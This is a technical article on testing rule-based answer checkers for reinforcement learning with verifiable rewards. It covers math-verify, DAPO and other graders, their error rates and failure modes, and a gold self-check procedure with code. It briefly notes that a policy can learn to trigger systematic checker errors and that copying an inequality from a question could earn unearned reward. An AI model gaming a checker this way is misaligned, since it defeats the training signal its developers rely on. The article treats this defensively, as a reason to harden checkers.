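# Testing Rule-Based Answer Checkers Before Reinforcement Learning

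## What an answer checker does and how it can be wrong

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on questions with known answers. The model writes several attempts at a question, and a small program compares the final answer of each attempt with the known one. A training algorithm then makes the attempts that passed more likely and those that failed less likely. The program is called an answer checker, or a verifier in many papers. Nobody reads the attempts, so a mistake in the checker goes straight into the training signal. Testing the checker before training is a way to look for such mistakes while they are still easy to fix. Most of the published evidence concerns mathematics, where answers are short and look easy to compare.

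*Tulu 3* (2024), a recipe for the later training stages of open language models, introduced the name. Until then, the reward usually came from a reward model, a second network trained to imitate people's preferences. *Tulu 3* replaced it with a function that gives a fixed reward for a verifiably correct answer and nothing otherwise. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, made the approach popular. A checker takes little compute to run and needs no human labels. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, notes that many researchers also assumed a checker would be hard for a model to game.

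### From question to reward

The training set stores a reference answer, called the gold answer, for each question. The policy (the model being trained) produces a group of *G* completions, or rollouts, for each question. The checker gives completion *i* a reward *r<sub>i</sub>* of 1 if it accepts the answer and 0 otherwise. Some recipes add a separate reward for good formatting.

A common way to turn these zeros and ones into a training signal is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO scores each completion against the others in its group. The score is the advantage:

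$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G) + \varepsilon}$$

Here ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes completions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the policy writes eight completions and two of them are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct completion gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If the checker wrongly rejects one of the correct completions, that completion's advantage falls from +1.73 to −0.38, the same as that of the six wrong ones, and training pushes the policy away from it. The other correct completion's advantage rises to +2.65 because it is now the only one rewarded.

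If the checker rejects both, all eight rewards are 0. Each reward then equals the mean, so every advantage is 0 and the question contributes nothing to the policy update. The same happens when all eight pass. Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that, with *k* accepted completions out of *G*, the update is the contrast between accepted and rejected completions multiplied by √(*k*(*G* − *k*))/*G*. This factor is largest for an even split and zero when the checker accepts all or none of the completions.

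Unanimous groups are common even with a perfect checker. If the policy solves a question with probability *p*, its *G* completions are all correct or all wrong with probability *p<sup>G</sup>* + (1 − *p*)<sup>*G*</sup>. On Big-Math, a collection of more than 200,000 problems with measured solve rates, Bay and Yearick put the share of such groups at 44 per cent for *G* = 8. An engineer who sees many all-zero groups cannot tell from that alone whether the questions are too hard or the checker is rejecting correct answers. *DAPO* (2025), a widely used variant of GRPO, filters out unanimous groups and samples more questions to fill the batch, so a question whose correct answers the checker always rejects drops out of training.

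### The steps inside a checker

A checker must first find the final answer in a long stretch of reasoning. Training prompts usually make this easier by requiring a fixed format. *DeepSeek-R1* gives the example of a box, which in practice means the `\boxed` command in LaTeX, the notation models use to write formulas. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a short extractor that takes the content of the last box. If there is no box, it looks for "final answer", then for "answer", each followed by a colon or an equals sign, and takes the rest of the line. If it finds neither, the accuracy reward is 0.

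Next the checker normalises the string, removing differences that don't affect its meaning. The checker in *Omni-R1* (2026), a paper on multimodal reasoning, standardises whitespace and punctuation and strips openers such as "Answer is". A normaliser may also have to treat LaTeX variants alike, such as `\frac{1}{2}` and `\dfrac{1}{2}`, which print the same fraction at different sizes.

Parsing turns the string into a mathematical object such as a rational number, a set or an algebraic expression, often with SymPy, a Python library for computer algebra. The parser may raise an error or time out. It may also misread the string, since (1, 2) can be a point or an open interval. The simplest checkers skip parsing and compare strings.

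A checker can compare an answer with the gold answer in several ways. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026), an audit of four checkers, describes one that tries three methods in turn. It first checks whether the two strings are identical. If they aren't, it checks whether the values agree within a relative tolerance of 10<sup>−4</sup>, so that an answer *a* passes against a gold answer *g* if |*a* − *g*| ≤ 10<sup>−4</sup>|*g*|. If that also fails, it uses SymPy to check whether the two expressions are symbolically equivalent, as (*a* + 5)(*b* + 2) and *ab* + 2*a* + 5*b* + 10 are. Hugging Face's math-verify library has its own version of these steps and lets the user choose whether it looks for LaTeX or plain expressions.

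The final step is the verdict. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines the whole checker as a function ψ(*x*, *y*, *y*<sub>ref</sub>) that returns 1 if the completion *y* is equivalent to the gold answer *y*<sub>ref</sub> given the question *x*, and 0 otherwise. The paper treats *x* as optional, and the textbook's reward function omits it, so in the textbook's version the question cannot influence the verdict.

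### One answer followed through the steps

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a real case from MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. The problem is to find the probability that exactly four of seven islands have treasure, if each island independently has treasure with probability 1/5. The gold answer is 448/15625. The model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, answered 0.028672.

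The model's answer, `0.028672`, exactly equals the reference answer, `\frac{448}{15625}`. Because 15625 is 5<sup>6</sup>, the decimal terminates, and the model did not round it. An exact-match rule still rejects the answer. Extraction works because the model put its number in a box. Normalisation leaves both strings unchanged because neither contains a stray space or full stop, and no such tidying could make them match. The rule does no parsing, so it compares the two strings as written, finds different characters, and gives the completion a score of 0.

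The missing step is parsing both strings as numbers. A checker that does this can reduce 28672/1000000 to 448/15625 and accept the answer without any tolerance. A numeric comparison also works, and Cai and colleagues report that their numeric check accepted the answer. But using a tolerance requires deciding how much rounding to accept. At a relative tolerance of 10<sup>−4</sup>, an answer rounded to 0.02867 would pass and one rounded to 0.0287 would fail.

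A fix to an answer checker helps only if it changes the step that fails. The search pattern in the textbook's extractor allows no braces inside the box, so it misses the answer in a completion that ends in `\boxed{\frac{448}{15625}}`, even though that answer is identical to the gold answer. The completion earns no accuracy reward unless the answer also appears after one of the fallback phrases. Improving the comparison step would not help, because the boxed answer never reaches it.

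Another kind of repair leaves the rules unchanged and sends every answer they reject to a judge, a language model that decides whether the answer matches the reference. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, call this a hybrid verifier (here, a hybrid checker). The judge can recover correct answers that no rule covers, but it also accepts some wrong ones. In the same appendix as the treasure islands example, Cai and colleagues show a judge accepting a completion full of empty boxes when the reference answer was −50.

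### Three outcomes and the rates they define

A checker can accept an answer, reject it, or return no verdict because it crashed or ran out of time. A training loop needs a number in every case, and if the surrounding code turns a crash into a 0, the crash looks like a rejection. Xin argues that tests should distinguish crashes from rejections. A checker that crashes on every wrong answer in a test set has accepted none of them, so a careless report would list its false-positive rate as zero.

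The rates are easiest to see with numbers. Here are invented counts for 1,000 completions:

| | Accepted | Rejected | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer correct | 720 | 80 | 10 |
| Answer wrong | 4 | 176 | 10 |

The 80 rejected correct answers are false negatives and the 4 accepted wrong ones are false positives. All the rates below except coverage leave out the 20 completions without a verdict.

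| Rate | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of all completions that get a verdict | 980/1,000 = 98% |
| False-negative rate | Share of correct answers that the checker rejects | 80/800 = 10% |
| Recall | Share of correct answers that the checker accepts | 720/800 = 90% |
| False omission rate | Share of rejected answers that are correct | 80/256 = 31% |
| False-positive rate | Share of wrong answers that the checker accepts | 4/180 = 2.2% |
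| Precision | Share of accepted answers that are correct | 720/724 = 99.4% |

The 80 mistakes are 10 per cent of the correct answers but 31 per cent of the rejected ones. The second figure, the false omission rate, also depends on how often the policy is right, even if the checker's error rates stay the same. Suppose a weaker policy gets only 200 of the 980 judged answers right. The checker then rejects 20 correct answers and about 763 wrong ones, and the false omission rate falls below 3 per cent.

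It is often unclear which error rate a published figure represents. Xu and colleagues re-examined answers that a checker had rejected and found that 38.5 per cent were correct. This is a false omission rate, but their abstract presents it as a share of all the model's responses, and Xin calls a figure of about that size a false-negative rate.

The false-negative and false-positive rates jointly affect training. In the invented example, a correct answer earns an average reward of 0.90 and a wrong one 0.022. Gupta and Joshi write the gap as *J* = 1 − ρ<sup>+</sup> − ρ<sup>−</sup>, where ρ<sup>+</sup> is the false-positive rate and ρ<sup>−</sup> the false-negative rate; here *J* is about 0.88. At *J* = 0, the reward carries no information about correctness. The formula assumes that errors occur at random among correct answers and among wrong ones, but the errors of real checkers do not. For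 example, an exact-match rule with a fraction as its gold answer rejects the decimal form every time. Gupta and Joshi call such errors systematic, and a policy can learn to avoid or trigger them.

### Errors that do not come from the checker

A correct answer can also earn 0 because the gold answer is wrong. A checker that works as intended then rejects the right answer and accepts the wrong one in the dataset. Xu and colleagues used two language models as annotators and found three such questions. Sometimes it is hard to tell whether the gold answer or the checker is at fault. In an experiment by Zhu that Gupta and Joshi survey, 16.4 per cent of the model answers collected as wrong labels were in fact correct, because gold answers were incomplete or equivalence checks failed. Repairing the checker does not correct a wrong gold answer, and feeding the gold answer back to the checker does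 not reveal the error, because a wrong answer still matches itself.

The remaining problem is that nobody has settled what counts as correct. Huang and colleagues mention 0.5π against 90° and "3 hours" against "180 minutes". The quantities are equal, but a grader might reasonably reject hours if the question asks for minutes, and a checker that never receives the question cannot account for that. Rounding, as with 0.0287 above, and required form raise the same issue. Cai and colleagues' standard example of a false negative is the rejection of 12/36 against a gold answer of 1/3, but a teacher who had asked for lowest terms would reject it too. The treasure question, as they print it, asks for no particular form, so the checker is wrong to reject 0.028672.

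Xin records in a table, called a contract, which kinds of input each checker is meant to handle. Rejecting a correct answer of a kind the contract covers counts as a defect. Xin classifies differences over boxes, units or introductory phrases as unclear specification. The contract covers unreduced fractions such as 12/36 for only two of the four checkers. Xin concedes that these assignments are a matter of judgement and publishes them so that others can dispute them. For a training run, the practical equivalent is to write down beforehand whether a missing unit is acceptable, how many digits are enough, and whether a fraction must be in lowest terms. Without these decisions, a tester cannot label a disputed rejection as right or wrong.

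### The available tests

Any test of a checker needs an independent source of correct verdicts, and the choice of source limits what the test can measure.

| Test | Source of the true verdict | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' reports | Inspection of single cases | Which failures have users already met? |
| Gold self-check: each gold answer as if a model had written it | The answer is identical to the reference | Can the checker read its own dataset? |
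| Equivalent rewrites of the gold answer | A rule that preserves mathematical meaning | Which changes of form cause a rejection? |
| Adversarial completions: wrong, empty or malformed | The tester built them to be wrong | What does the checker accept by mistake, and what makes it crash or hang? |
| Labelled sample of rejected answers | People or a judge | How many real rejections are mistakes? |
| Controlled training runs | Separate benchmarks | Does a better checker produce a better model? |
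| Audit of a run in progress | People or a judge, repeatedly | Do the errors change as the policy changes? |

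## What developers report about math-verify and other checkers

Several reinforcement-learning frameworks compute their mathematics rewards with math-verify, a Python library published by Hugging Face. Its documentation, source code and many bug reports are public, so before running any tests, a team can learn which answers the developers meant to accept and which failures users have already encountered. These sources rarely show how often a failure occurs.

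### How math-verify finds and compares an answer

The library has two main functions. `parse` turns text into mathematical objects, and `verify` compares two parsed results. The README of Hugging Face's *Math-Verify* has an example in which the gold answer is a union of two sets and the model has listed the four elements. Slightly adapted, it runs:

```python
from math_verify import parse, verify

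gold = parse(r"${1,3} \cup {2,4}$")
prediction = parse(r"${1,2,3,4}$")
verify(gold, prediction)   # True
```

The caller chooses what `parse` looks for. `LatexExtractionConfig` finds LaTeX, `ExprExtractionConfig` finds plain expressions such as 1/2, and `StringExtractionConfig` finds literal strings such as the letter of a multiple-choice option. By default, the library looks for LaTeX and plain expressions. It recognises LaTeX only inside a LaTeX environment, for example between dollar signs or in a `\boxed` command. The README warns against combining the string option with the others, because a search for an option letter can pick up a stray "A" from the reasoning.

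A long completion usually contains many expressions. Math-verify tries its search patterns in order, from the most specific answer format to the most general, and starts with the last match when a pattern matches several times. It returns the first candidate that it can convert to a SymPy object. If it cannot convert the model's final answer, it can move on to an earlier expression, and the reward then depends on a number from the middle of the working. Hugging Face recommends telling the model to box its answer and setting `boxed_match_priority` to 0.

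The library then cleans up the candidate answer by repairing malformed fractions such as `frac13`, reducing *x* = 1 to 1, dropping the unit from 10 cm and turning 10% into 0.1. These conversions help the checker accept correct answers written in a different form, but they also discard information. Without units, 10 km looks the same as 10 cm. Any test set should also include a percentage question whose gold answer is 10 and a completion that ends in 10%, because the library turns that completion's answer into 0.1.

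`verify` starts with the methods that need the least computation. It compares the normalised strings, then checks whether SymPy stores the two expressions in the same form, as it does for *a* + *b* and *b* + *a*. For numeric expressions, it compares values to a set precision and tries to simplify the difference to zero. It compares matrices and finite sets element by element, and it treats *a* < 2 and 2 > *a* as the same inequality.

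The precision setting can determine whether a checker accepts an answer. CAMEL-AI's *Source code for camel.verifiers.math_verifier*, a wrapper around the library, rounds to 6 decimal places by default, while Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation* gives a rounding setting of 10. A model's answer of 0.333333 matches 1/3 at six places but not at ten, where 1/3 becomes 0.3333333333. The checker that Xin describes uses a relative tolerance of 10<sup>−4</sup>, so it wrongly accepts 20,001 against a gold answer of 20,000, which rounding to six places would reject. Rounding to six places makes a different mistake by treating 0.0000001 and 0.0000004 as equal.

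The README recommends stricter settings for rewards than for benchmark scores, including `malformed_operators=False`, which turns off the repair of broken LaTeX so that a model in training learns to write valid LaTeX. A correct answer in broken notation is then intentionally scored 0. The same answer may therefore receive different scores in training and on a benchmark, even if both use math-verify. The README appears to predate the current release, so option names need checking against the installed version.

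### Why the order of the arguments matters

`verify` takes the gold answer first and the prediction second, and swapping them can change the verdict. The README documents two cases.

| Gold answer | Prediction | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 < *x* < 2 | (1, 2) | Accept |
| (1, 2) | 1 < *x* < 2 | Reject |
| 101 | *a* + 2*z* = 2*z* + *a* = 101 | Accept |
| *a* + 2*z* = 2*z* + *a* = 101 | 101 | Reject |

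Hugging Face made math-verify treat inequalities and intervals differently to prevent reward hacking. If a question asks the model to solve an inequality, the model could copy the inequality from the question, and a checker that treated every inequality as equal to its solution set would reward the copy. However, a model that solves the problem and writes the solution as 1 < *x* < 2 also gets no reward when the dataset stores an interval. The option `allow_set_relation_comp` permits the comparison in both directions, but it also allows copied inequalities to be rewarded.

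The way math-verify handles chains of equations is less deliberate. It is hard to tell whether a string with several equals signs is an equation that answers the question or a calculation that ends in the answer. `verify` uses the form of the gold answer as a guide and assumes it has already been cleaned. If a dataset instead stores whole calculations as gold answers, a model that gives only the result loses the reward.

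Swapping the arguments raises no error. Order makes no difference for plain numbers, which make up most answers, so a casual trial would probably not reveal the mistake. Testing a pair such as 1 < *x* < 2 and (1, 2) in both orders does reveal it.

### Releases and the parser runtime

Math-verify 0.9.0 came out on 10 January 2026, according to the Python Package Index's release feed (PyPI, 2026), and was still the newest version at the end of February (piwheels, *math-verify*, 2026). Piwheels lists 17 releases, 15 of which appeared between 21 January and 27 February 2025. Many early results thus come from a library that was changing every few days, and readers cannot tell exactly which checker a paper from that period used unless it gives the version number.

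The parser depends on ANTLR, a tool that generates parsers from a grammar, and the generated code needs a matching runtime package. Math-verify supports runtimes 4.9.3, 4.11.0 and 4.13.2, and the user picks one at installation, for example with `pip install math-verify[antlr4_13_2]`. The README recommends always naming the runtime. The depscope package index entry *math_verify* still lists the same three choices for version 0.9.0. Another package in the training environment may require a different runtime, so a checker that works on a developer's laptop can fail in the training image.

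Some frameworks raise no error when math-verify is missing. TorchRL, PyTorch's reinforcement-learning library, checks for math-verify when it starts and compares plain strings if it doesn't find it, as PyTorch's *Source code for torchrl.envs.llm.reward.math* shows. If only one of two machines has math-verify installed, the same training script can give different rewards for an answer of 0.5 when the gold answer is 1/2. An engineer can catch this by recording which comparison method ran.

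### Timeouts in threads and worker processes

SymPy can get stuck on a complicated expression, so math-verify limits its running time with `signal.alarm()`, a Unix timer that interrupts a running program. Python allows this timer only in the main thread of a process. Developers of verl, an open framework for reinforcement learning, ran into the restriction because their reward workers call the checker from a pool of threads. According to a pull request (a proposed code change), the timer raised a `ValueError` there. If the reward function catches such an error and returns a default of 0, every completion earns 0, even if it is correct.

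An earlier fix in verl turned off the timeout, which let the checker run in a thread but meant that one difficult expression could block a worker indefinitely. The pull request would run `parse` and `verify` in a pool of four processes. Each process has its own main thread, so the alarm works, and the caller waits at most 30 seconds for a result. Python's process pool does not stop a calculation that has already begun when the caller stops waiting, so the alarm inside the worker still has to stop it.

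Other frameworks also use worker processes, but with different limits. OpenEnv allows 5 seconds per request, uses between two and eight workers by default and retries once after an infrastructure failure. *MathRubric*, a reward class built on math-verify, also allows 5 seconds and has up to 50 workers. CAMEL-AI's default timeout is 30 seconds. A slow comparison may therefore finish in one framework and time out in another. If the 5 seconds include time waiting for a free worker, a busy system could also time out on an easy answer. Testing one completion at a time cannot reveal this, so the test needs as many simultaneous requests as the training run will make.

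When a comparison fails, math-verify tries other methods, but the code that calls it determines what reaches the training loop. The function proposed for verl returns 0 if either the gold answer or the completion yields no expression. An unreadable gold answer therefore gives every completion a 0, as if the model had failed the question each time. CAMEL-AI's wrapper has a separate error status that distinguishes a crash from a rejection. A team using a wrapper without such a status can log exceptions before the wrapper turns them into zeros.

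### String matchers and other alternatives

NeMo RL, NVIDIA's training framework, includes the checker that accompanied DAPO, in a version adapted from verl that does not use symbolic algebra. The code, available in NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.environments.dapo_math_verifier* (2025), fits on a page, and its behaviour is easy to follow.

The checker keeps only the last 300 characters of the completion. It searches them for "Answer:", takes the rest of the line after the last match, and normalises that string and the gold answer with the same list of replacements. The reward is 1 if the two strings are then identical and 0 otherwise. Because it never calls SymPy, it cannot get stuck on a simplification. But the replacement list deletes unit words such as "hours" and "minutes", and it deletes the articles "a" and "an" wherever a space follows them, including where *a* is a variable. Working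 through the code by hand gives these results:

| Gold answer | Text after "Answer:" | Strings compared | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| `1,000` | `1000` | `1000` and `1000` | Accept |
| `\frac{1}{2}` | `\dfrac{1}{2}` | unchanged | Reject |
| `a+b` | `a + b` | `a+b` and `+b` | Reject |
| `3 hours` | `180 minutes` | `3` and `180` | Reject |
| `3 hours` | `3 minutes` | `3` and `3` | Accept |

In the last two rows, the checker rejects an answer equal to the reference length of time and accepts a wrong one. The third row shows a clear defect, since the answers differ only in spacing.

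The same file has a strict boxed mode, which takes the last box in the final 100 characters and compares its contents with the gold answer without normalisation, so `1000` fails against `1,000`. Because `\boxed{}` itself takes up 8 characters, the answer can have at most 92. According to a comment in the code, the longest answer in MATH-500 has 159 characters, so strict mode rejects it by default even if the model reproduces it perfectly.

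Exact matching is sensible when there are few possible answers. NVIDIA recommends it once extraction has reduced a completion to a standard value, such as one allowed letter in a multiple-choice test. Extraction can still pick the wrong answer, though. NVIDIA's sample code takes the first "Answer:" followed by a letter, whereas the DAPO checker takes the last match. If a model writes "Answer: B" and then corrects itself to "Answer: C", the sample code grades B instead of C.

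Other checkers combine string rules with SymPy. cobi-inc's *math_grader* accepts an answer if the normalised strings match or if SymPy can reduce the difference to zero, but it deliberately rejects unreduced fractions and decimal versions of integers, so 12/36 fails against 1/3 and 5.0 fails against 5. The grader for Qwen2.5-Math, a family of mathematics models from Alibaba, exists in several adapted copies. ModelScope's *Source code for trinity.utils.math_eval_utils* keeps only the parsing for one boxed prompt format and simplifies or removes calls to external tools. A result for "the Qwen grader" may not apply to such a copy.

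*Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026) measured how much the choice of scorer can matter by grading the same completions in three ways. Qwen3-8B answered each of the 500 problems in MATH-500 eight times. The prompt specified a last line beginning with "Answer:", but the model often put its answer in a box and left that line out.

| Checker | Score |
|---|---|
| DAPO matcher | 18.55% |
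| DAPO matcher, with a search for a box if it finds no "Answer:" line | 78.15% |
| math-verify | 96.35% |

Looking for the answer in the box added 59.6 points, and switching from string comparison to math-verify added another 18.2. The second gain includes matches between equivalent forms, such as 0.5 and 1/2 or 2√2 and √8. On AIME 2024, where all answers are integers, switching to math-verify added only 2.5 points. A string matcher may therefore do well enough on one dataset and badly on another. The experiment used an internally extended DAPO matcher with a rule for `\dfrac`. NVIDIA's copy lacks that rule, so the figures do not apply exactly to NeMo RL.

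The developers then trained Qwen3-8B to write shorter solutions and graded it again. Its score rose from 18.55 to 84.97 per cent under the DAPO matcher but fell from 96.35 to 93.00 per cent under math-verify. The trained model often ended with a plain "Answer:" line and no box. The DAPO matcher could read this format, but math-verify's pattern for plain expressions recognises only numbers and arithmetic, so it missed answers such as "Evelyn" or a bare LaTeX fraction. A second pass that boxed the text after "Answer:" and ran math-verify again recovered 129 of the 4,000 completions and raised the score to about 96.2 per cent, so most of the apparent decline came from math-verify failing to extract answers.

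### What Hugging Face's score table shows

The README opens with a claim that math-verify has the highest accuracy of the available evaluators on the MATH dataset, supported by three numbers:

| Evaluator | Score |
|---|---|
| Harness | 0.0802 |
| Qwen | 0.1288 |
| math-verify | 0.1328 |

These are almost certainly the scores of one unnamed model under three graders, not the accuracy of the graders themselves, since a grader that gave the right verdict only 13 per cent of the time would be useless. The README also argues that a new library is needed because existing evaluators underestimate models.

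A higher model score does not establish that a grader is more accurate. If a model is right with probability *p*, its expected score *s* under a checker with false-positive rate ρ<sup>+</sup> and false-negative rate ρ<sup>−</sup> is

$$s = p\,(1-\rho^-) + (1-p)\,\rho^+$$

The score rises when the checker accepts more answers, whether correct or wrong, and would reach 1 if the checker accepted everything. Several combinations of model accuracy and checker error fit a score of 0.1328. The model might be right 14 per cent of the time, with a checker that rejects about 5 per cent of its correct answers and accepts no wrong ones. Or the model might be right 13 per cent of the time, with a checker that accepts every correct answer and about 0.3 per cent of the wrong ones.

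The lead over the Qwen grader is also small. On MATH's full test set of 5,000 problems, a gap of 0.0040 is 20 answers. The two graders may disagree on more than 20, because disagreements in opposite directions cancel out in the total. Reading the disputed answers would show which grader is better on this set, and would take an afternoon at most if there are only a few dozen.

Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) offers better evidence for the gap between math-verify and the older grader. The company re-scored all 3,751 models on its public leaderboard, using 1,324 of the hardest problems from MATH. On average, models were credited with 61 more correct answers, which raised their scores by 4.66 points. Scores for Qwen models more than doubled. Scores for DeepSeek models almost tripled, because those models usually box their answers, and the old grader expected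 a sentence beginning "Final answer is" and could not read boxed answers.

The post supports these totals with individual cases that a reader can check. The old grader found no answer in a completion ending with 5 in a box. It could not parse 100% or a union of intervals, and it rejected 0.333333 against 1/3. These examples make it very likely that much of the gain comes from correct answers the old grader had missed, but they do not measure how many wrong answers the new one accepts. One row of the post's table shows math-verify reading a box containing 41 as 4. This may be a typo, but if the library did drop the second digit, the error would be hard to detect from a total score.

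### How the Skywork-OR1 team chose a checker

In *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe choosing a checker to train their Skywork-OR1 family of open reasoning models. They considered five: verl's version of the original MATH checker, which matches strings; the Qwen2.5 grader; math-verify; and the checkers from PRIME and DeepScaleR, two other open training projects.

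The team first read through each parser's output and the resulting verdicts on a small set of problems with solutions and answers. The Qwen2.5 parser dropped the exponent from a boxed *a*<sup>2</sup>. A checker that drops the exponent from both the response and the reference answer will accept *a*<sup>3</sup> as a match for *a*<sup>2</sup>. The PRIME checker occasionally stalled. The team excluded both without measuring how often these failures occurred, which seems reasonable, since a single stalled worker can hold up a training step.

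Next they ran the remaining checkers on completions they already had. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, one of the models they planned to train, had attempted each problem several times to help them estimate the problem's difficulty. Using a subset of NuminaMath-1.5, a large collection of competition problems, they counted the attempts each checker accepted per problem and compared the distributions. They found only trivial differences between math-verify versions 0.5.2 and 0.6.0.

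The distributions could not show which checker was right, so the team also had people judge answers. It concluded that verl's MATH checker and DeepScaleR's checker both had higher false positive and false negative rates than math-verify. The report gives neither the rates nor the number of answers people examined. The finding is a good reason to try math-verify first, but another team can't use it to predict its own error rate and would need a labelled sample to measure recall on model outputs.

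The final reward function has four steps:

1. It extracts the answer that follows the reasoning.
2. It parses this answer with math-verify and keeps the string representation.
3. If that string is identical to the gold answer, it accepts. Otherwise it falls back on `verify`.
4. For this fallback it wraps the gold answer in `\boxed{}` before running the comparison.

The direct string comparison protects against some parser failures, because an answer that already matches the gold answer passes even if math-verify would misread the gold answer. He et al. call wrapping the gold answer crucial, because parsing it bare can alter the expression. Math-verify's extraction rules probably explain this. They recognise LaTeX only inside an environment, such as dollar signs or a box, and datasets often store answers without one. Given a bare `2\sqrt{2}`, a search for plain expressions might find only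 the number 2. The checker would then compare the model's answer with 2 and could reward a wrong one. verl's math-verify wrapper also boxes the gold answer.

The team also used math-verify to select its data. It extracted answers again from the written solutions and kept only problems where the result matched the stored answer. This can remove wrong gold answers, but also correct ones that the library cannot read. Before training, the team dropped every problem on which all 16 attempts had failed, which was 21.4 per cent of the mathematics problems for the 7B model and 20.7 per cent for the 32B model. The checker may have rejected correct answers to some of these problems. He and colleagues warn that math-verify can fail on unusual formatting and on problems with several answers. Once such problems have been removed from the dataset, a test on the remaining ones cannot detect the fault.

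### What a maintained library leaves to the team

A team that adopts math-verify does not have to write a parser for intervals, sets and matrices, and it benefits from the mistakes of earlier users. An index of the repository lists 57 issues from 54 people, with an average closing time of 14 days. A few minutes of reading or manual testing can expose defects in some of the other checkers, such as the lost exponent and the 92-character limit. Of the checkers compared here, math-verify is the best-supported starting point for answers beyond integers and option letters.

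Most of the remaining risks come from how a team connects the library to its own data and training code. The stored answers may lack the delimiters the parser needs, or the prompt may ask for a line the extractor cannot read. A wrapper may swap the arguments or turn a timeout into a 0. These faults depend on the team's dataset, prompt and wrapper, so the library's developers cannot test for them. An upgrade can also change the verdicts, so a team needs to keep its test cases and rerun them whenever it changes the version or settings.

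## Running the checker on the dataset's own gold answers

A team can test most of how the checker, data and training code work together before it has a model to train. In the gold self-check, the team gives the checker each gold answer as if the policy had written it, and every answer should earn a reward of 1. This requires no labeling because the answer and the reference are the same string. If the checker cannot parse a gold answer, that question can't be used for training.

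### The procedure

The tester puts each gold answer into a short completion, in the format the training prompt specifies, and passes it to the exact reward function that will run in training, with the same library versions, timeouts and number of workers. The completion should also contain a line of working with an unrelated number, so that the test can expose an extractor that picks the wrong number.

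```python
def wrap(answer):
    return ("Counting the cases gives 7919.\n"
            "The answer is $\\boxed{" + answer + "}$.")

def outcome(item, answer):
    try:
        r = reward(item.question, wrap(answer), item.gold)
        return "accept" if r == 1 else "reject"
    except TimeoutError:
        return "timeout"
    except Exception as error:
        return "exception: " + type(error).__name__

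for item in dataset:
    parsed = parse_gold(item.gold)        # None if it finds nothing
    printed = None if parsed is None else to_latex(parsed)
    log(item.id, item.source, answer_type(item.gold), item.gold,
        self_check=outcome(item, item.gold),
        printed=printed,
        round_trip="no parse" if printed is None
                   else outcome(item, printed))
```

Here `reward` and `parse_gold` stand for the team's production code. The `printed` and `round_trip` entries belong to two companion tests described below. The code compares `parsed` with `None` because Python can treat a gold answer of 0 as false, and a simple truth check would then report it as missing.

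If a wrapper turns errors into zeros, the `except` branches never run, so the tester has to log the error inside the wrapper. Xin runs each comparison in a separate process with a five-second limit. If the production function adds a reward for good formatting, the test should log only the accuracy part.

The tester then groups the failures by answer type and by data source, because a type that fails every time may barely lower the overall pass rate. Xin drew gold answers from MATH, Big-Math and GSM8K (school word problems) and found set or interval notation in only 0.1 per cent of them. A checker that rejected every answer in that notation could still pass 99.9 per cent of the self-check. Failures in only one source often come from how that source stores its answers. If one collection stores its formulas with dollar signs around them, the template above produces dollar signs inside dollar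 signs for that collection only.

### Why the test must use the whole path

A test that calls the comparison function directly, with the gold answer on both sides, skips extraction. It would miss problems such as a search pattern that cannot match nested braces or a limit on the length of a boxed answer.

Xin's results show how much the wrapping around a gold answer can matter. Xin made 19,952 test strings by putting gold answers in boxes, and 9,980 by putting "The answer is" before them instead.

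| Checker | Boxed answers accepted | Answers after "The answer is" accepted |
|---|---|---|
| math-verify, LaTeX extraction | 75.1% | 39.6% |
| math-verify, plain-expression extraction | 8.0% | 28.2% |
| String normaliser from DeepSeekMath | 0.0% | 48.9% |

Under Xin's contract, these rejections don't count as defects, but they would still be lost rewards in a training run. The template should therefore copy the format of real completions, including the dollar signs.

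Even a test of the whole path can leave the parser unused. Liquid AI, a model developer, grades MATH-500 with a checker that first looks for an exact string match and tests for mathematical equivalence only if that fails. The Skywork reward function also begins with a string comparison. When a gold answer is checked against itself, the strings are identical, so such a checker accepts it at the first step and would score 100 per cent even with a broken parser. A pass therefore shows that the policy can earn the reward by writing the gold answer exactly as stored, but not whether other correct forms would earn it.

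The two companion tests cover the parser. The first checks that the parsed gold answer is not empty. It must parse the gold answer exactly as production does, including any step that first puts the answer in a box.

The second test prints the parsed gold answer as LaTeX, puts the printed form into a completion and runs the reward function again. The printed form often differs from the stored one. For example, SymPy prints the interval `[0,1)` as `\left[0, 1\right)`, so the string comparison fails and the checker has to parse both sides. If the reward is no longer 1, either the value changed during parsing or printing, or the checker cannot read the printed form. For a plain integer, the two strings are usually the same, so the test adds nothing.

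The second test misses some parsing errors. Suppose the parser parses `2\sqrt{2}` as 2. The completion then contains the printed value, 2, and the checker accepts it because it still parses the gold answer as 2. The mistake shows up only when the stored and printed forms are compared. A dataset of 100,000 items is too large to compare by hand, but a short script can pick out the pairs in which a root, an exponent or some digits have disappeared.

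### Where the 94 per cent figure comes from

The best-known gold self-check compared the gold answers in the MATH dataset with themselves, and the checker accepted only about 94 per cent of them. The checker, part of EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used program for benchmarking language models, parsed each answer with SymPy. The figure comes from an undated page on parsing problems in Hugging Face's *evaluation guidebook*. Xin quotes it and attributes it to Hugging Face in 2025. If the test covered all 5,000 questions in MATH's test set, about 300 gold answers failed.

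The guidebook prints three of the failing strings:

- `[0,1)`
- `(-\iny,-5]\cup[5,\iny)`
- `-\frac{1}{{}2x}`

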